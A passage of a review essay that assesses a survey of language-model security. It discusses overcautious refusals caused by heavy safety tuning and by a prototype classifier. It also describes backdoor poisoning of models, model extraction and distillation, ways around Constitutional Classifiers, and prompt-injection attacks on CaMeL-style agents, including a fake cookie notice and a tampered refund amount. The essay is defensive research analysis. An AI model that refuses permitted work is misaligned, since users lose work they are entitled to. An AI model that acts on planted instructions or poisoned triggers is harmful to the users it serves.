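| Stage of training | Instruction tuning | Pretraining |
| Size of models | 770 million to 11 billion parameters | 600 million to 13 billion parameters |
| Poison | 20–400 examples among about 5,000 | 100–500 documents among 6–260 billion tokens |
| Effect of the trigger | Model misjudges the tone of a text | Model writes gibberish |
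| Training data for larger models | Same amount | More, roughly in proportion to size |
| Result for larger models | Attack works better | Attack works equally well |

Because of these differences, 100 and 250 are not competing estimates of the same threshold. The results on model size are also compatible. Wan and colleagues held the training data constant, so their larger models had no extra clean data to dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues trained their larger models on more clean data, and the attack still worked. A bigger training set therefore helps an attacker, since it offers more places to plant the same few hundred documents.

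Souly and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to that of Wan's team, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when given a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

It is less certain that such an attack would succeed against a commercial model. The largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained was less than a tenth the size of GPT-3, and writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the instruction and safety training that normally follows pretraining. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

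### Finding V: copying a model

Finding V is that research on extracting models or their parameters is scarce and mostly theoretical. Yao and colleagues give three reasons: the models have too many parameters, companies keep the details of the most powerful ones secret, and strict filtering of outputs limits what an attacker can learn. They do, however, cite numerous studies that extracted training data.

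The finding reasonably described the literature in 2023. Researchers had recovered the parameters of small neural networks through queries, but their methods did not carry over to language models, partly because of the models' size. In March 2024, three months after the survey's preprint, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, a team that included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They recovered the complete last layer of two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer converts the model's internal state into a score for each token in its vocabulary. They also determined the width of gpt-3.5-turbo (how many numbers make up its internal state) and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000.

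None of the three obstacles the survey names prevented this attack. Size made it more expensive, but not enough to deter a company or even a determined individual. Secrecy did not help, because the attack revealed what OpenAI had kept secret, and OpenAI confirmed that it worked. Filtering the content of answers did not help either, because the attack relied on numerical scores that the service reported along with its text. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google restricted their services in other ways that made the attack harder or more expensive.

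Still, the last layer is a small part of a model, and Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that a better technique would not be enough to recover the deeper layers. Many different sets of inner parameters produce exactly the same outputs, so an attacker cannot identify the real set through any number of queries. In one of Khilar's toy models, an attacker could not determine 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in an inner layer. The share is this high partly because the inputs used only 8 of the 64 available dimensions, and Khilar leaves a proof for realistic models to future work. If the argument carries over to those models, Finding V is right that stealing a full set of parameters is infeasible, but for a reason that Yao and colleagues don't mention.

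However, someone can build a rival product without the original parameters by training another model to imitate the original's answers, a process known as distillation. The imitator doesn't need to know the model's design or recover parameters that have no effect on its outputs. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) puts the cost of copying commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere at under $300. Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, so they are much simpler to imitate than a chatbot.

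Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes copying on a far larger scale. The company accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, and says the developers were trying to copy Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and using software tools. Anthropic bases the attribution on IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies.

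These are one company's allegations against its competitors, and Anthropic also uses them to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation in *Fortune*, places it in a long debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when companies apply it to their own models. It does not say how much the three developers' models improved, so the figures indicate only the scale of the attempt, not whether it succeeded.

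Even so, an attempt with 16 million exchanges is hardly theoretical. Finding V holds for recovering all of a model's parameters, but it is a poor guide to the risk that a competitor will copy what a model can do. Filtering offers little protection against this kind of copying, because the copier wants ordinary, permitted answers. Anthropic's example is a request for careful data analysis, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

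## Defences in architecture, training and use

Yao and colleagues arrange defences by when they act: in the design of the model, during its training, or while it answers a request.

| Stage | Defence | What it changes | What it mainly counters | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Greater capacity | The size of the model | Altered inputs | Poisoned training data |
| Architecture | Knowledge graphs, cognitive architectures | The facts and reasoning aids available to the model | Errors, more than any attack | Planted instructions |
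| Training | Corpus cleaning | The training text | Leaks of personal data, toxic or biased output | Poison that looks like ordinary text |
| Training | Adversarial training | The training examples | Altered inputs | Alterations unlike those in training |
| Training | Safety alignment, safe instruction tuning | The responses that training rewards | Harmful requests | Unfamiliar jailbreaks |
| Use | Processing the request | The text that reaches the model | Jailbreaks that depend on exact wording | Harmful requests that survive rewording |
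| Use | Detection during generation | Whether the model continues | Backdoor triggers, altered inputs | Attacks that leave no unusual trace |
| Use | Checking the output | The answer that reaches the user | Harmful answers | Actions the model has already taken |

A diagram in the survey uses lines to connect defences to the attacks they can work against, but it doesn't show what share of attempts each defence stops.

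### Architecture

The main architectural defence is capacity, roughly the number of parameters. Yao and colleagues cite studies in which larger models coped better with inputs that an attacker had altered. They also cite a finding that larger models train better under differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training record.

Elsewhere in the survey, Yao et al. write that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. This can be true even if larger models are better at resisting altered inputs, because the two attacks act at different times. An altered input exploits gaps in what the model has already learned, and a model with a better grasp of language is less likely to misread a sentence because of one changed word. Poisoning exploits the learning itself, and a larger model can often learn a pattern from fewer examples, including one that an attacker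 planted. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and Souly and colleagues found no effect of model size when the larger models also trained on more clean text.

The evidence for the other architectural defences is thin. A knowledge graph is a database of facts and the relations between them, and a cognitive architecture is a model of how memory and reasoning work together. Connecting either to a language model may make the model's answers more accurate, but that would not stop any particular attack on the survey's list. The works the survey cites as efforts to improve LLM safety in this way include a 2020 review of knowledge graphs and a psychology book about human thought.

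### Training

Corpus cleaning has five steps. Developers identify the language of each text, remove toxic material, reduce bias, strip out personal identifiers such as names, and delete duplicates. The last two steps make personal data harder to extract, because a model can't reproduce a phone number that was not in its training data and is less likely to memorise a passage that appears only once. But none of the steps is designed to detect poisoned data, so they can miss a few hundred documents that contain a trigger phrase but are polite, free of personal data and different from one another.

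Yao and colleagues describe work by Edoardo Debenedetti and others showing that cleaning data by deleting duplicates before differentially private training undermines the privacy guarantee and can create a new leak. The guarantee limits the influence of any one record, but deduplication lets one record determine whether another stays in the training set.

In adversarial training, developers add deliberately altered inputs to the training examples so that the model learns to handle them. This mainly protects against altered inputs when the model is in use. The survey's class of "adversarial attacks" leaves out such inputs but includes poisoning, so a reader who matched the defence to the class by name would wrongly conclude that adversarial training is a remedy for poisoning.

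Safety alignment uses judgements from people or other models to steer a model towards acceptable behaviour. One simple method is safe instruction tuning, in which developers add examples of safe responses to harmful requests. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions and up to 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals. Without the safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that they checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples made its answers much less harmful and did not lower its scores on general benchmarks. Yao and colleagues report that adding about 3% safe examples improved safety substantially.

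Yao and colleagues do not mention the drawback of adding more safety examples. A model trained with 2,000 of them was overly cautious in answering more than half of 50 harmless questions that used alarming words innocently, as in "shoot a photo". Models whose safety examples were phrased as questions were more likely to comply with harmful instructions than models whose examples were phrased as instructions. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests and expected that experts could still jailbreak their models.

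### Use

Some defences change the request before the model receives it. Paraphrasing it, or splitting it into different tokens, can disrupt a jailbreak that depends on an exact string of characters. Paraphrasing is less useful against a harmful request in plain words, because the request keeps its meaning. Yao and colleagues write that such processing blocks most malicious use, but they give no figure.

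The survey defines detection during generation as examining a model's intermediate results, such as the activity of its neurons, but several of its examples don't fit that definition. One method looks for out-of-place words in the input, and another checks whether several finished answers agree. Methods like these can expose a backdoor trigger or an altered input, but a jailbreak in fluent prose may contain nothing unusual for them to detect.

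The last step is to check the answer, for example by using a separate model to classify it as harmful or harmless. This can catch a jailbreak however the user worded the request, but it comes too late if the original model has already sent an email or deleted a file.

### Why layers don't simply multiply

Every defence misses some attacks, so developers combine several. Suppose a chatbot has three layers of defence and each stops 90% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that gets through is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

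If 5% of attacks are in a language that none of the layers handles, those attacks will get past all three, even though each layer can still stop 90% of attacks overall. Just over 5% of all attacks would then get through, about 50 times the first figure, and a fourth layer that couldn't handle the language either would barely reduce that.

The 0.1% is also the success rate for a single attempt, so someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so a rate measured on old attacks may not hold for new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection fared far worse against attackers who adapted to them. A defence's score against a fixed set of attacks therefore tends to overstate how well it will work against real attackers.

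### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) combine two of the survey's stages, checking the request and checking the output. The method starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which a language model uses to generate training examples. One classifier trained on these examples judges requests, and another judges answers. The output classifier updates its verdict at every token, so it can stop an answer partway through. When the rules change, developers can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

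The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that would work on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. The ten test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, no one submitted a method that drew answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai.

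A later, much more practical version blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. The human attackers spent their 3,000 hours testing the earlier version, not the one with this low refusal rate.

Sharma and colleagues also measured the effect of adding layers of defence, using a sample of the prompts from the human testing. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% of the time against one with safety training. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%. Adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%, which means it stopped three quarters of the attacks that had got past the other layers. Nearly all of the reduction on these prompts came from the classifiers.

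Attackers later found they could split or disguise harmful content so that neither classifier detected it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a system that judges each answer together with the request. A probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity and needs very little compute, monitors every conversation. It passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

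| | Rebuilt earlier system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost, relative to the earlier system | 100% | 3.5% |
| Real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Serious weaknesses found | 13 in about 695,000 attempts | 1 in about 198,000 attempts |

The clearest improvement is that the new system needs less computation. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the gain is much smaller against their own rebuilt version of the earlier system. The security result is encouraging but rests on few cases. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, and would have found about four at the earlier system's rate. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated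 tools. All these figures come from Anthropic and concern one narrow field of dangerous knowledge.

In the same experiments, Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors on a collection of real jailbreak attempts. Two classifiers built from language models made more similar errors than a classifier and a probe did, so pairing the probe with one classifier worked better than pairing two classifiers. It also used less compute.

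A defence can also fail for reasons unrelated to how accurately it classifies text. In the 2025 test, a deployment error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one attacker appear to have found a universal jailbreak. In the survey's terms, the error was a non-AI-inherent flaw, even though the classifier was there to stop an AI-inherent attack.

### Limiting what a compromised model can do

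Yao and colleagues leave out defences against non-AI-inherent vulnerabilities, so they cover ways to keep the model from going wrong but not ways to limit the damage if it does. Ordinary security engineering can limit that damage. For example, an email assistant can have permission to draft messages but not send them, model-written code can run in isolation from the rest of a server, and a person can approve payments. These measures can help no matter which trick fooled the model.

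CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds limits of this kind into an agent. Suppose a user asks the agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but never the notes, and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It can't use tools such as email.
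3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks whether the security policy allows that data to go there.

An instruction hidden in the notes can still corrupt the summary. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that such an instruction can change the value of a variable but can't control the privileged model. It therefore can't add a step that emails the notes to a stranger.

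This protection has gaps. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it does not defend against jailbreaking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, and found that a fake cookie notice could steer an agent to a malicious website by exploiting a step already in its plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that when several agents work together, one may pass on text from an untrusted source and the next may treat it as a trusted request. Their extension sends instructions and data through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the extension.

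CaMeL reduces usefulness by widely varying amounts. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, say it originally completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday work such as handling email and bank payments. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks on the same benchmark but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In a test of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. Foerster and colleagues kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

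*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, November 2026), the newest and least favourable of these evaluations, tested attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. In one case, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The order record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence puts the correct amount at $1,074.99. The attacker only needs the agent to enter the wrong amount in an otherwise ordinary refund.

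| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Detecting and removing suspicious text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

CaMeL allowed the fewest attacks, but it also completed few tasks, which gave attackers fewer chances to interfere. Dividing the first column by the second gives about 18 successful attacks per 100 completed tasks without a defence and 10 with CaMeL. The comparison is crude because the two columns come from separate runs, but it suggests that much of CaMeL's apparent security here could come from completing so few tasks. Zhang and colleagues wrote the security policies for CaMeL, and other policies might let it complete more.

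Removing suspicious text was the better compromise for most of the tasks in this test, but it too had a weakness. Attacks that stated a false goal succeeded only 2.4% of the time. Attacks that misstated a fact, such as the authorised refund, look much like the information the agent needs, and they succeeded 12.1% of the time.

### Finding VI: architecture and safe instruction tuning

Safe instruction tuning was a recent development when Yao and colleagues wrote Finding VI, but by 2025 Sharma and colleagues treated a safety-trained model as the ordinary starting point for stronger defences. Researchers have also extended safety training from harmful requests to prompt injection by teaching models to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources.

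Such training sometimes works where outside controls don't. *INFUSE* (2026) reports tests of three added defences on agents that run commands on a computer. Only Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, measurably improved security. A simplified control based on CaMeL left the success rate of attacks about the same, although this result doesn't apply to CaMeL in general.

The other half of Finding VI, that research on architecture and safety is scarce, has held up better. CaMeL changes the system around the model, Constitutional Classifiers add detectors, and safety training adjusts the model's parameters, but none of them shows whether one neural network design is inherently safer than another. Yao and colleagues attribute the scarcity to the high cost of training, but Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models to study poisoning, so cost does not rule out such experiments.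 The question matters most for prompt injection, because a network that could keep commands and data separate would remove the weakness that CaMeL works around.
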